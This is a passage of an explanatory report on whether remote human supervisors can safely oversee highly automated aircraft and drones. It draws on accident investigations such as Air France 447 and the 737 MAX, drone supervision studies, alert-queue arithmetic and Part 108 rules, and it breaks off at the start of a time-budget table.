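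EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that these operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. Its main concerns were fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks, pilots' physical needs and how to detect that the lone pilot was incapacitated. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) add in *Report on pilot incapacitation management* that something has to keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot can take over. A Level 3A aircraft could do this while its AI was working, but if the AI was at fault, it too would need something else to keep it safe until a human could take over.

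### What professionals believe

Surveys reach far more professionals than simulator studies do, but they collect opinions. In its survey on AI ethics, EASA asked 231 aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Average acceptance was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, and two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. Their concerns included loss of skill. The responses help show what would make people accept a system, and respondents may have noticed changes at work that no experiment has yet captured, but the survey did not measure whether anyone's skill had declined.

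*User Centered Design (VII)* (2021) reports a University of Texas survey of 5,879 pilots in 12 countries, in which attitudes to automation differed more between countries than between airlines in the same country. The share of pilots who would avoid reprogramming the flight computer when busy ranged from 35 to 64 percent across countries. These answers do not show which pilots would notice a fault sooner.

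People can overestimate or underestimate their own performance. The reactor operators reported more difficulty as automation increased, although the researchers could not detect any effect on how they handled the valve. Casner's pilots said they seldom practised flying by hand, but they still did it well. They did poorly on skills they rarely had occasion to test. A supervisor who has never had to override a Level 3A system would have even less experience to judge from.

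## What accident investigations show

Accident reports describe crews who faced real danger after months of uneventful work. Simulator studies cannot reproduce the danger, and few can reproduce such a long quiet period. Flight recorders store the aircraft's movements, the pilots' control inputs and the sounds in the cockpit, so investigators can often establish to the second what happened and what the crew did. They have more trouble establishing what the crew knew, especially if no pilot survived.

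### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Tsamados and colleagues list the crash and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island among the most notable results of the out-of-the-loop problem. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months after the crash and published its final report in July 2012.

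The captain had left to rest less than ten minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The less experienced one was the pilot flying, which in cruise meant managing the autopilot. They discussed the turbulence ahead, adjusted the weather radar, turned 12 degrees off their route to avoid bad weather and warned the cabin crew to expect bumps. The BEA found no sign of drowsiness. The co-pilots were on the loop, supervising the autopilot while it made the small, continuous corrections of the inner loop.

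At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" at once. Within two seconds, the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. He countered with large side-to-side movements and pulled the nose up, and the stall warning sounded briefly twice. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy is to lower the nose.

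The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning started again and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above its cruising height, and then fell. When the captain returned, 97 seconds after the disconnection, it was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. The recording ended 263 seconds after the disconnection.

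The table shows what the crew probably knew at each point, judging from their words, their control inputs and the BEA's analysis.

| Time after disconnection | Perceived | Understood | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The disconnection alarm | That someone had to fly by hand, but not why | More turbulence |
| 11 seconds | The loss of speed readings | That the readings had failed, but not which procedure applied | No sign that they foresaw the climb |
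| About 20 to 40 seconds | The climb, at least by the other co-pilot | That they should descend | No sign that they foresaw a stall |
| 46 seconds | Uncertain, since neither mentioned the stall warning | Not the stall; the pilot flying may have thought they were going too fast | Unknown |
| 97 seconds | The shaking and the raised nose, probably, by the returning captain | Not the stall, by any of the three | Unknown |
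| 207 seconds | The falling altitude | Still not the stall | That they would soon be at 10,000 feet |

The crew detected a problem immediately but never understood it, partly because of the aircraft's displays. The computers had detected that the speed measurements disagreed, but no message reported this. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Guidance bars on the main display vanished and reappeared, at times indicating a climb. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have made the stall warning harder to notice.

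The stall warning then became misleading. The system was designed to reject measurements of the wing's angle when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped during the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the correct response, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he apparently responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it.

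The pilots' interventions turned a passing fault into an emergency. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, and a BEA simulation found that if the pilot flying had made no inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in height or nose angle. The other co-pilot prolonged the false readings on his colleague's display by switching to a different data source just as the original was about to recover. Tsamados and colleagues write that the operators in such cases were powerless to act, which does not fit the first minute of this accident. A Level 3A supervisor who overrode a system without understanding it could also turn a passing fault into an emergency.

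The captain was closest to the safeguarded role, since he was away from the controls and came back when called. When he returned, the aircraft was close to its cruising height but falling fast, and his two colleagues told him they had lost control and did not understand why. The BEA concluded that he would have needed to ask them what had happened, but the urgency prevented it. About 20 seconds after his return, it was doubtful that any crew could have recovered the aircraft. The resting captains in the A350 trial found it much easier to catch up, but their aircraft's systems had diagnosed the failures automatically and their colleagues had time to brief them.

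The BEA's list of contributing factors includes surprise, a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, and the absence of a clear display of the speed disagreement. It does not include being out of the loop, although the report connects the surprise with cruise flight, when events move slowly and pilots concentrate less. A pilot who had been flying by hand would probably have known which thrust and nose angle kept the aircraft level, and could have held them. But that pilot would have faced the same false speeds, confusing messages and unreliable warning. The accident is therefore strong evidence that pilots may not understand a problem after being alerted to it, but weaker evidence that they failed to understand it because they had been supervising the autopilot.

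People on the ground took much longer to realise that anything was wrong. Radio contact over that part of the ocean was often poor, so controllers treated the aircraft's silence as normal. The first formal emergency message came about six hours after the crew's next report was due. The BEA found that a working data link would probably have alerted a controller as soon as the aircraft left its assigned altitude. The controller could not have saved the aircraft, but a remote supervisor could also mistake missing information for an uneventful flight.

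### Two approaches with falling airspeed

The Air France crew knew at once that the automation had stopped, but the crews in two other accidents thought it was still controlling their speed.

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, wrongly displayed −8 feet. The automatic throttle responded to this reading by reducing thrust as if the aircraft were about to land. The aircraft was still at 1,950 feet, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*. To stay on the approach path, the autopilot kept raising the nose as the speed fell.

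*Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) explains that three pilots were in the cockpit: a captain acting as instructor, a first officer flying under supervision and a safety pilot observing. None of them responded to the falling speed until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, warned them of a stall.

Thrust stayed at idle for about 100 seconds, which looked normal for much of that time because the aircraft had joined the approach from above and needed to lose both height and speed. The speed fell below its target at about 750 feet, and the stick shaker started at about 460 feet. At a normal rate of descent, the displays would have shown the low speed for roughly 25 seconds before the stick shaker started, while the crew were busy with the landing checklist. When the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, the automatic throttle, which was still engaged, pulled them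 back. By the time the crew restored full thrust, the aircraft was too low to recover, and nine people died in the crash.

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot flying had inadvertently put the automatic throttle into a mode that did not maintain speed. *Automation in Aviation*, a technical report for the American research organisation MITRE (Gawron, 2019), quotes the official finding that the probable causes included this "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. Contributing factors included the system's complexity, poor documentation and training, and fatigue.

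The aircraft dropped below its target speed of 137 knots about 35 seconds before impact and had slowed to 118 knots with 16 seconds left. The crew advanced the thrust levers about eight seconds before impact, by which time the instruments had shown the low airspeed for a little under half a minute.

Both accidents fit the out-of-the-loop problem better than Air France 447 does. The crews had handed over control of their speed to automation and were late to notice that it was falling. On the Asiana flight, however, the pilot had switched off the autopilot and was steering the approach by hand, so he was out of the loop only for speed. Involving supervisors in one part of a task may therefore do little for their awareness of the rest.

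The Asiana crew responded quickly to the low-speed warning, advancing the thrust levers roughly three seconds after it sounded. But the warning came about 11 seconds before impact, and jet engines need several seconds to build up thrust from idle, so the response was too late.

### Crews who were already flying

If supervising automation caused these failures, crews who were actively flying should do better. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents and US Airways flight 1549 provide conflicting evidence on this.

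Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, false readings from a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Flight control software called MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that pilots would counter such a movement within seconds.

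The Lion Air captain countered MCAS, the automated system pushing the aircraft's nose down, more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. The Ethiopian crew had more information, because after the first crash Boeing and the American regulator had described the symptoms and the remedy, which was to switch off the electric motors that moved the tail. The crew did this but could not then move the tail by hand at high speed. When they switched the motors back on, MCAS activated again.

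The Lion Air pilots were flying by hand and struggling to control the aircraft, so declining vigilance, complacency and passive processing cannot explain their confusion. They lacked essential information. By Merat and colleagues' definition, they were out of the loop even while flying, because they did not understand the automation. But using the term that way only restates that they were confused. A crew's failure to understand their aircraft does not by itself show that supervising the automation earlier had made them less able to intervene.

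On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese less than two minutes after taking off from New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain took over from the first officer about 12 seconds later. Three and a half minutes after the collision, he landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

The crew had just taken off and were closely involved in the flight, which probably helped them succeed. But the emergency was also far easier to understand than Air France 447's. The pilots saw the birds, heard the impacts and felt the loss of thrust, and their speed readings remained correct. The automation also kept working after the engines lost thrust. The captain started an auxiliary power unit early, which kept the electrical systems running, and the flight control computers continued to protect the aircraft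 from a stall.

How clear the fault was explains these outcomes at least as well as whether the crew were in the loop. Pilots who were flying coped with the clear fault on flight 1549 but not with the obscure one on the 737 MAX. On Air France 447, pilots who had been supervising an autopilot also failed to cope with an obscure fault. The A320 trial with newly woken pilots came close to the remaining combination, an out-of-the-loop pilot facing a clear fault. Those crews put out their engine fire, although one of the woken pilots judged himself unfit to help. These cases are few and differ in many other ways, so they only suggest that an alert that correctly identifies the fault could help a Level 3A supervisor more than an instruction to stay attentive.

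### The 26 cases

Gawron's report includes a table of 26 accidents and incidents, from a 1972 crash near Miami to Asiana 214. Endsley later classed 15 of the 26 cases (58 percent) as problems of being out of the loop or of lost situation awareness. Twenty-seven percent involved confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36 percent involved difficulty operating it. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the categories overlap.

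The Miami crash is a clear example of the first category. The crew became absorbed in an apparent landing gear fault, and a light force on the control wheel disengaged the setting that held their altitude. An alert sounded as the aircraft descended, but they did not hear it. Other cases have much less to do with supervision. An airliner crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994 after severe icing caused a sudden roll that the crew could not correct. A Boeing 737 ran off the runway in Chicago in 2005 after the pilot used reverse thrust late.

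The 58 percent is not an estimate of how often automation leaves crews out of the loop, because the cases are not a random sample. Gawron presents them as examples from a 1996 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the agency's collection of lessons from accidents. Of the 26 cases, 24 date from 1996 or earlier. The table leaves out Air France 447, Turkish Airlines 1951 and both 737 MAX accidents, the second because of its date. Endsley gives totals without showing how each case was classified, and the 36 percent does not match any whole number of cases out of 26.

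Experts can also classify the same accident differently. Kaber and Endsley treat the Boeing 747's fall over the Pacific in 1985 as a case of late detection, and according to the table in Gawron's report, the autopilot masked the approaching loss of control. In a second list in the same report, the aviation researcher Charles Billings attributes the accident to a "lack of mode awareness". These descriptions could all be true, but each would put the accident in a different category.

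Gawron also summarises a survey of problems with cockpit automation by Funk, Lyall and Riley (1995), who drew on research papers, accident and incident reports and expert opinion. Only 2 percent of the citations they collected concerned pilots being out of the control loop, compared with 13 percent for poorly designed displays and 7 percent for overconfidence in automation. These percentages measure how often people mentioned each problem, and many of the other categories describe the same difficulty in different words. Still, the difference between 2 percent and 58 percent shows how much the result depends on the definition.

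Voluntary reports from pilots may understate how often they lose track of the automation's mode. When the FAA's team reviewed such reports together with accident records, it found a lack of mode awareness in only 6 percent and incorrect settings in 28 percent. The team suggested that the first figure was low because people have difficulty reporting what they were not aware of.

### Flights that did not crash

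Accident reports describe crews who did not recover, and usually leave out those who had the same problem and landed safely. In its investigation of Air France 447, the BEA partly corrected for this by studying 13 other flights in which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, but every aircraft stayed within safe limits of speed and angle.

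The 13 other crews who had unreliable speed readings did not understand the situation much better than the Air France 447 crew. Four did not identify the readings as unreliable, and the BEA found no evidence that any of the 13 had applied the correct procedure. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and most crews who heard it were surprised by it or doubted it. Unlike the Air France 447 crew, they kept the nose at about its cruising angle or descended. All 13 crews survived without applying the procedure, which someone who had read only the Air France 447 report might not expect.

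This comparison is also limited because the BEA could study only flights for which it had crew reports and recorded data, and it left out several others for lack of information. But the comparison shows that the out-of-the-loop problem can be common and still rarely lead to a crash.

Gawron's table lists similar cases involving the Airbus A320, on which pilots could set a descent either as an angle or as a speed in feet per minute. In 1988, a crew approaching Gatwick meant to descend at three degrees but were in the wrong mode, and almost landed three miles short. In 1990, a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet a minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error. In 1992, another crew apparently set 3,300 feet a minute instead of 3.3 degrees and crashed near Strasbourg. The same mistake can therefore lead to an incident or a disaster, depending on chance, terrain and weather.

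The Lion Air aircraft had also completed a flight with the same fault the evening before it crashed. With a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motors that moved the tail and continued to Jakarta. That flight became well known only because of the crash.

### The effects of hindsight

Readers of an accident report know from the first page that the aircraft is stalling, so they can recognize the stall warning as the signal that mattered. The crew had to pick it out from everything else they could see and hear. The BEA tried to allow for this by considering whether another crew would have reacted the same way. It judged that any crew would have been surprised and that others might well have ignored the first, brief stall warnings. It could not determine why the pilot flying kept pulling the nose up, but it offered several possible reasons, including the distraction of the roll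 and his earlier wish to climb above the clouds.

In written testimony to the US Congress, Endsley (2019) reported that when researchers recreated an accident involving automation, 10 of 12 pilots made the same error. This suggests that the aircraft's design makes the mistake likely, so a different crew would not have helped much. A recreation is better evidence of this than the accident report alone, although pilots in a simulator may expect something to go wrong.

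The flight 1549 investigation shows the danger of assuming that a crew had more time than they did. In simulations, some pilots landed at an airport after turning back immediately after the bird strike, but they knew it was coming. When investigators added a 35-second delay to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the attempt to return failed.

Hindsight also affects how people assign blame. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed a 2023 acquittal and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". Airways reports that the court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe", which the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with the known risks of pitot icing and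 inadequate pilot training. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal and noted that the decision went against the public prosecutor's submissions.

The court had to assign blame, which was not the purpose of the BEA's investigation. The verdict shows that a court may hold a system's makers and operators responsible when people fail to handle a fault the companies knew about, even if those people had the authority and the controls to handle it. It does not settle whether the crew could have recovered the aircraft.

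### Accident rates across generations of airliners

Accident reports omit the flights that automation saved, because a flight on which nothing goes wrong rarely produces a report. Long-run accident rates give some idea of what is missing. Safety statistics often divide jet airliners into four generations: the first jets of the 1950s, later types with better autopilots, types with electronic displays and flight computers from the 1980s, and types whose computers prevent the pilot from exceeding safe limits. Each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents than the one before, from several per million flights for the earliest jets to around one in ten million, or lower, for the newest.

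Automation does not explain all of the improvement in safety. Engines, weather forecasting, ground-proximity warnings, air traffic control and crew training also improved, and airlines with more money and stricter regulators tend to fly newer aircraft. But the figures make it very unlikely that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019) likewise notes that automation and complexity contributed to several major accidents during two decades in which airline safety improved significantly.

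The share of accidents that happen because the crew were out of the loop can grow even as the overall accident rate falls. Suppose an older generation of aircraft has ten fatal accidents in ten million flights, one of them from this cause, and a newer generation has two in the same number of flights, again with one from this cause. The share has risen from 10 to 50 percent, but a passenger's risk from this cause has not changed, and the total risk has fallen by four-fifths. Even if Endsley's 58 percent were an accurate estimate for all accidents that involve automation, it would not show that the automation did more harm than good.

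The low accident rates do not show that a Level 3A aircraft would be as safe, because they come from airliners with two trained pilots on board, who deal with many faults before anyone is hurt. The 13 flights in the BEA's comparison count as accident-free in the statistics, although the automation disengaged on every one and the crew had to fly. The rates therefore measure how well pilots and automation perform together. They cannot show how many of those flights would have ended safely if the only person able to intervene had been on the ground.

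## Systems already supervised from a distance

A supervisor on the ground can fall out of the loop as easily as a pilot watching an autopilot, and receives less information about the aircraft. Companies already supervise delivery drones from the ground, often with one person responsible for dozens. These operations provide some evidence about routine supervision but very little about emergencies.

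### What changes on the ground

A pilot on board can feel the aircraft sink, hear an engine change pitch, smell smoke and look out of the window. A remote supervisor receives only what the sensors measure, the data link carries and the designers chose to display. But the supervisor is out of danger, can call on colleagues, and can see weather and traffic across a whole region.

The data link adds a delay. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator, so a signal that goes up to it and down to an aircraft travels at least 72,000 km, which takes about a quarter of a second at the speed of light. A supervisor who sends a command therefore waits at least half a second to see its effect, and the equipment that encodes and relays the signals adds to the delay. This is a serious problem for someone steering by hand, who sees the result of each correction late, adds another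 in the meantime and overshoots. Someone choosing a new altitude is hardly affected, because the autopilot does the steering.

If the link fails, the supervisor cannot override anything, and the aircraft has to follow a preprogrammed procedure. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a common one for small drones, which is to fly back to the launch point. This works only if the drone can still determine its position and the way back is clear. A Level 3A aircraft would have no human safeguard until the link returned, and an electrical fault could disable both the radio and the sensors the AI relies on at once.

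### One pilot, 76 drones

Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs one of the largest fleets. Its pilots watch whole service areas from remote centres. Wing says the drones plan their own routes, check their own condition and respond to problems. Wing's slides give a ratio of one pilot to 32 aircraft in its US operations.

Researchers at Oregon State University worked with Wing to test higher ratios of drones to pilots. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) report on six Wing pilots who each supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas for two separate hours. On average, about 30 drones were in the air during the first hour and about 76 during the second. Each hour included an encounter with one crewed aircraft, an encounter with two, and a weather change that required the pilot to pause deliveries. The researchers asked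 the pilots questions about situation awareness during the simulations and estimated their workload from heart rate, eye movements and other signals.

The pilots answered about 93 percent of the awareness questions correctly in the first hour and 96 percent in the second. Their estimated workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the two hours. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that supervising more drones harms a pilot's performance.

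The study does cast doubt on the idea that workload rises in proportion to the number of aircraft. Adams and colleagues modelled the work of watching *n* drones as

w = a(1 + r ln n),

where *w* is the workload, *a* is the workload of watching one drone, and *r* sets how quickly workload grows. The logarithm reflects the efficiency with which people scan a display. With their value of 0.5 for *r*, watching 30 drones is 2.7 times as much work as watching one, and watching 76 is 3.2 times as much. The number of drones rises by a factor of two and a half, but the workload by only 17 percent. Their full model, which also included the unexpected events, still predicted that pilots would be overloaded in both hours, and the measurements suggested that they were not.

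The evidence on awareness is weaker. Every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, so practice could have hidden any harm from the extra drones. The awareness questions were also fairly easy. One asked which aircraft was flying most erratically, and when no crewed aircraft posed a threat, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display as correct. The other two asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status and whether its operation would change in the next few minutes, and the right answer was usually no.

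The change in the weather was a harder test. In the first hour, four of the six pilots had not responded correctly two minutes after it appeared, and three still had not after five. Adams and colleagues think these pilots probably had not noticed it. The pilots knew roughly when to expect an update, but it appeared as a few lines of coded text, which are easier to miss than an alarm. They did better in the second hour, probably because they had learned what to look for.

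The study's most important limitation for Level 3A is that it left out emergencies. Wing's pilots can intervene mainly by pausing the system, which stops more drones from leaving, or by ordering a drone to land immediately. The researchers excluded the landing command because pilots rarely use it, and designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that no pause was necessary. The pilots were also actively watching traffic and weather, which put them on the loop. The study therefore provides little evidence about how someone who waits for an alert would deal with a failing aircraft.

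NASA has studied the same question, but has less experience with real flights. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) notes that the agency's early research on collision-avoidance displays assumed no more than one aircraft per pilot. Researchers at NASA's Langley centre later flew five drones at once, but Aerospace America reports that each drone had its own supervisor and that the team tested one person supervising several drones only in simulation. Samantha Emerson, a scientist at Aptima, which NASA hired to work on the problem, says in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios* that there is no systematic method for setting a safe ratio of people to drones. The ratio depends on the aircraft, the mission and the person's tasks, among other things.

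### When ten aircraft need help at once

Watching more drones may add little work, but a supervisor who has to handle alerts one at a time can still face a long queue. Suppose one person supervises ten drones, each drone raises an alert once every 20 flight hours on average, and each alert takes three minutes to handle. Together, the drones raise one alert every two hours on average, so handling alerts takes up 2.5 percent of the supervisor's time.

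If an alert from one aircraft doesn't make an alert from another more likely, only about one alert in 40 has to wait because the supervisor is busy, and the average wait is about two seconds. On these figures, the supervisor could apparently take on many more aircraft.

Suppose a satellite-navigation outage affects all ten aircraft at once. The supervisor starts on the first alert immediately, the second after three minutes and the tenth after 27. The average wait is 13.5 minutes, even though the number of aircraft and the time per alert are unchanged. The reassuring figures depend on alerts arising independently, and here they share a single cause.

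A company that set its ratio by measuring how busy its supervisors were would miss the danger, because an outage would barely change their average workload. In a working year of 2,000 hours, this supervisor would spend about 50 hours, or 2.5 percent, on ordinary alerts. One outage would add half an hour, raising the share to just over 2.5 percent.

The 27 minutes is illustrative. A supervisor who recognised the common cause might deal with later alerts faster, or send one command to the whole fleet. But diagnosing ten aircraft that report slightly different symptoms could take longer than three minutes each. Storms, a failed ground station, a faulty software update or a sudden airspace closure could cause similar clusters of alerts. NASA's *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* used a sudden airspace closure to make operators reroute several drones.

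People may also struggle to understand simultaneous events before they start handling them. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings of simulated search missions to 26 students on a drone software course. In the recordings, drones changed their behaviour and displayed explanations. When several events happened at once, 83 percent of the students could not understand or check all of them. The researchers then redesigned the display to give a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision was low. Supervisors have less to read with this design, but they also get less help when a drone makes a wrong decision with high confidence. One drone in the recordings had misidentified a ball as a person and started to follow it.

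### Rules for drone fleets

Current US rules for small drones forbid one person to operate several at once, according to ASSURE (2021), a research alliance working for the FAA. The FAA can make exceptions, and its *Certificate of Waiver* for Wing allows Wing's pilots to operate more than one drone at a time.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general framework for drones flying beyond their operator's sight, usually below 400 feet. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. Four days before that deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule had been under White House review since July.

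Under the proposal, the *flight coordinator* would have the role most like a Level 3A supervisor's. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the coordinator would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for training and overall safety. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. DroneUp, a drone operator, objects that replacing the remote pilot weakens established standards and makes it less clear who is accountable. But coordinators would still need training, and a certificate is useful only if it tests what the job requires. A coordinator who never steers needs to be good at diagnosing faults and deciding which aircraft to help first.

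The proposal does not fix the number of drones per coordinator. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person could safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. A delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval would be limited to 100 aircraft across its whole fleet. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case.

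Including emergency conditions is sensible, because the supervisor in the ten-aircraft example would easily pass a test based on normal conditions. But the result depends on which emergencies the company and the FAA consider. A supervisor might be able to handle an engine failure on one of ten aircraft but not a loss of satellite navigation on all ten.

The EU also has no general ratio of pilots to drones. Its 2019 drone regulation requires operators to assess the risks of most flights beyond the pilot's sight and get authorisation from a national authority. The regulation's standard scenarios, which let operators make certain flights without individual authorisation, allow a pilot to fly only one drone at a time. For other flights, the number depends on what the authority approves.

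The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A Level 3A drone would not meet this definition while its supervisor could override it, even if it had full authority over its flight. Its operator would still have to designate a remote pilot, who would be subject to rules written for someone much more involved. Mobility Alliance's *White Paper on a Strategy for Enabling 'Specific' Category BVLOS UAS Operations* (2025) criticizes Europe's rules of the air for relying heavily on a pilot's own view of the surroundings. The paper comes from the drone industry, which wants rules that make large operations easier, but its description of the mismatch is fair.

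### Ground supervisors for air taxis and airliners

These drone rules will not settle how many pilotless air taxis one person may supervise. Part 108 would not allow drones to carry people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). The EU puts drones that carry people in a separate category, where both the aircraft and the operator need certification.

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary that is developing a pilotless air taxi, has tested the supervisor's role in a simulation with NASA. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a supervisor who oversaw three aircraft on fixed routes near San Francisco and spoke to air traffic controllers, both in routine flight and when something went wrong. The researchers measured workload, situation awareness, task delays and how quickly the supervisor responded to communications,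 but AVweb gives no results. A quick reply to a controller would not show that the supervisor could understand a fault quickly, because the controller says which aircraft needs attention and often what to do.

The European project SAFELAND developed a more detailed plan for airliners with one pilot on board and support from the ground. In *Toward single pilot operations*, Martins, Lieb and colleagues propose that one ground operator should watch several aircraft in cruise, but only one during departure or arrival. The operator should therefore already have an adequate picture of an aircraft near the ground if its pilot becomes incapacitated.

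If a pilot became incapacitated in cruise, the aircraft would disable the cockpit controls and continue on autopilot along its last cleared route. Operators on the ground would then manage the flight without using a stick or throttle. The cruise operator would try to reach the pilot by radio, take control briefly, and then hand the aircraft to a stand-by operator with no other aircraft to watch. The stand-by operator would build enough situation awareness before taking over, then choose an airport from a list and send the route to the aircraft, which would land itself.

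This plan avoids the queue by adding a stand-by operator. It suits pilot incapacitation, which is rare and seldom affects two flights at once. Martins and colleagues cite an Australian study that found 29 cases per million departures. One stand-by operator would help much less in a navigation outage that affected every aircraft.

The plan also assumes that the automation keeps working and that the data link has little delay and no gaps in coverage. Those assumptions are reasonable for an emergency that begins with the pilot. At Level 3A, the emergency may begin with the automation, and the stand-by operator would then depend on the system that had failed. Martins and colleagues also note that transferring control between ground stations with different settings can cause an abrupt manoeuvre or even a loss of control.

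### Why a driverless car can wait and an aircraft usually cannot

Driverless cars also rely on people in remote centres, but most of them do not have to act within seconds. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) explains that a highly automated car should come to a safe stop when it meets a problem it cannot handle. A remote operator can then look through its cameras and confirm that it is safe to proceed. In a Nissan system, the operator draws a path around an obstacle and the car follows it.

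Stopping the car gives the operator time to build situation awareness from nothing. It also makes simultaneous alerts less dangerous, because the operator can deal with ten stationary cars one at a time. A stationary car may still block an ambulance or cause a collision, and Mutzenich and colleagues report disagreement over whether a car should stop in a line of traffic.

Remote assistance also cannot help in an emergency that develops before the car can stop. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Its software determined that emergency braking was necessary only 1.3 seconds before the collision, too late to ask a remote operator for help.

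An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, because its wings produce lift only while it moves forward. Circling only postpones the landing. A helicopter or air taxi may be able to hover, but hovering takes a lot of power, and a battery may last only minutes. An aircraft is safe without further action only once it has landed, which requires a suitable place and enough control to get there.

Suppose each aircraft in the ten-aircraft example had 20 minutes of battery left and could not land without help. The last three would run out of power before the supervisor reached them. Ten driverless cars in the same queue would delay their passengers and perhaps the traffic behind them.

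Small delivery drones are closest to cars in this respect. According to Wing's slides, its aircraft weighs 5.3 kg. It can hover and land in many places where an airliner could not. The safe operation of 32 such drones by one pilot is therefore weak evidence that one person could supervise several large aircraft, even if their software were equally reliable.

### What operating records can and cannot show

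Operating records have an advantage over experiments because they cover real flights in real weather, with supervisors doing their ordinary jobs. DroneXL's *Wing* (2026) reports that Wing says it makes thousands of home deliveries a day. Records of that many flights can show how often drones turn back, lose their link or land early, and whether a design has a common fault.

Delivery counts are weaker evidence about rare disasters. Wing's *A rule for the future*, an argument about Part 108, cites more than 600,000 deliveries as evidence that the company knows what safe operation looks like. Even if none of those flights had ended in a serious accident, the true rate of such accidents could be as high as about one in 200,000 flights. This is the usual 95 percent upper limit, roughly three divided by the number of flights, and it assumes the flights were independent and equally risky.

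As with airline accident rates, a good record does not show how much is due to the supervisors and how much to the aircraft. If one delivery in 100,000 needed an urgent human decision, there would have been about six such cases in 600,000 deliveries. Even if the supervisors had handled all six correctly, their true success rate could be as low as about 61 percent, again with 95 percent confidence.

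Companies also choose what to publish, and a delivery total is easier to advertise than a list of late interventions, which could damage the business. California required companies testing driverless cars to report how often a human took over from the automation, and why. Mutzenich and colleagues cite Waymo's 2019 figures of 110 takeovers in 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,182 miles. These figures are old and come from test driving, but they show how a regulator can obtain information that companies might not volunteer. A regulator still cannot determine from them whether a remote operator would have acted in time.

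Part 108 would give the FAA a fuller record for drones. According to the rule's fact sheet, operators would have to report unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, failures of automated data services, and any flight that caused more than $500 in property damage. The fact sheet does not list how long a supervisor took to respond to an alert, or missed alerts that led to no damage. Operators could record both automatically. Without these records, a regulator could count the emergencies that ended badly but could not tell in how many others the supervisor responded too late to affect the outcome.

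## Is there enough time? Comparing the seconds needed with the seconds available

A supervisor's intervention can work only if it takes less time than the emergency allows. Comparing the time needed with the time available gives a **time budget**.

### Adding up the seconds

An intervention by a remote supervisor has seven steps. The times below are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| Step | What has to happen | Time |
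|---|---|---|
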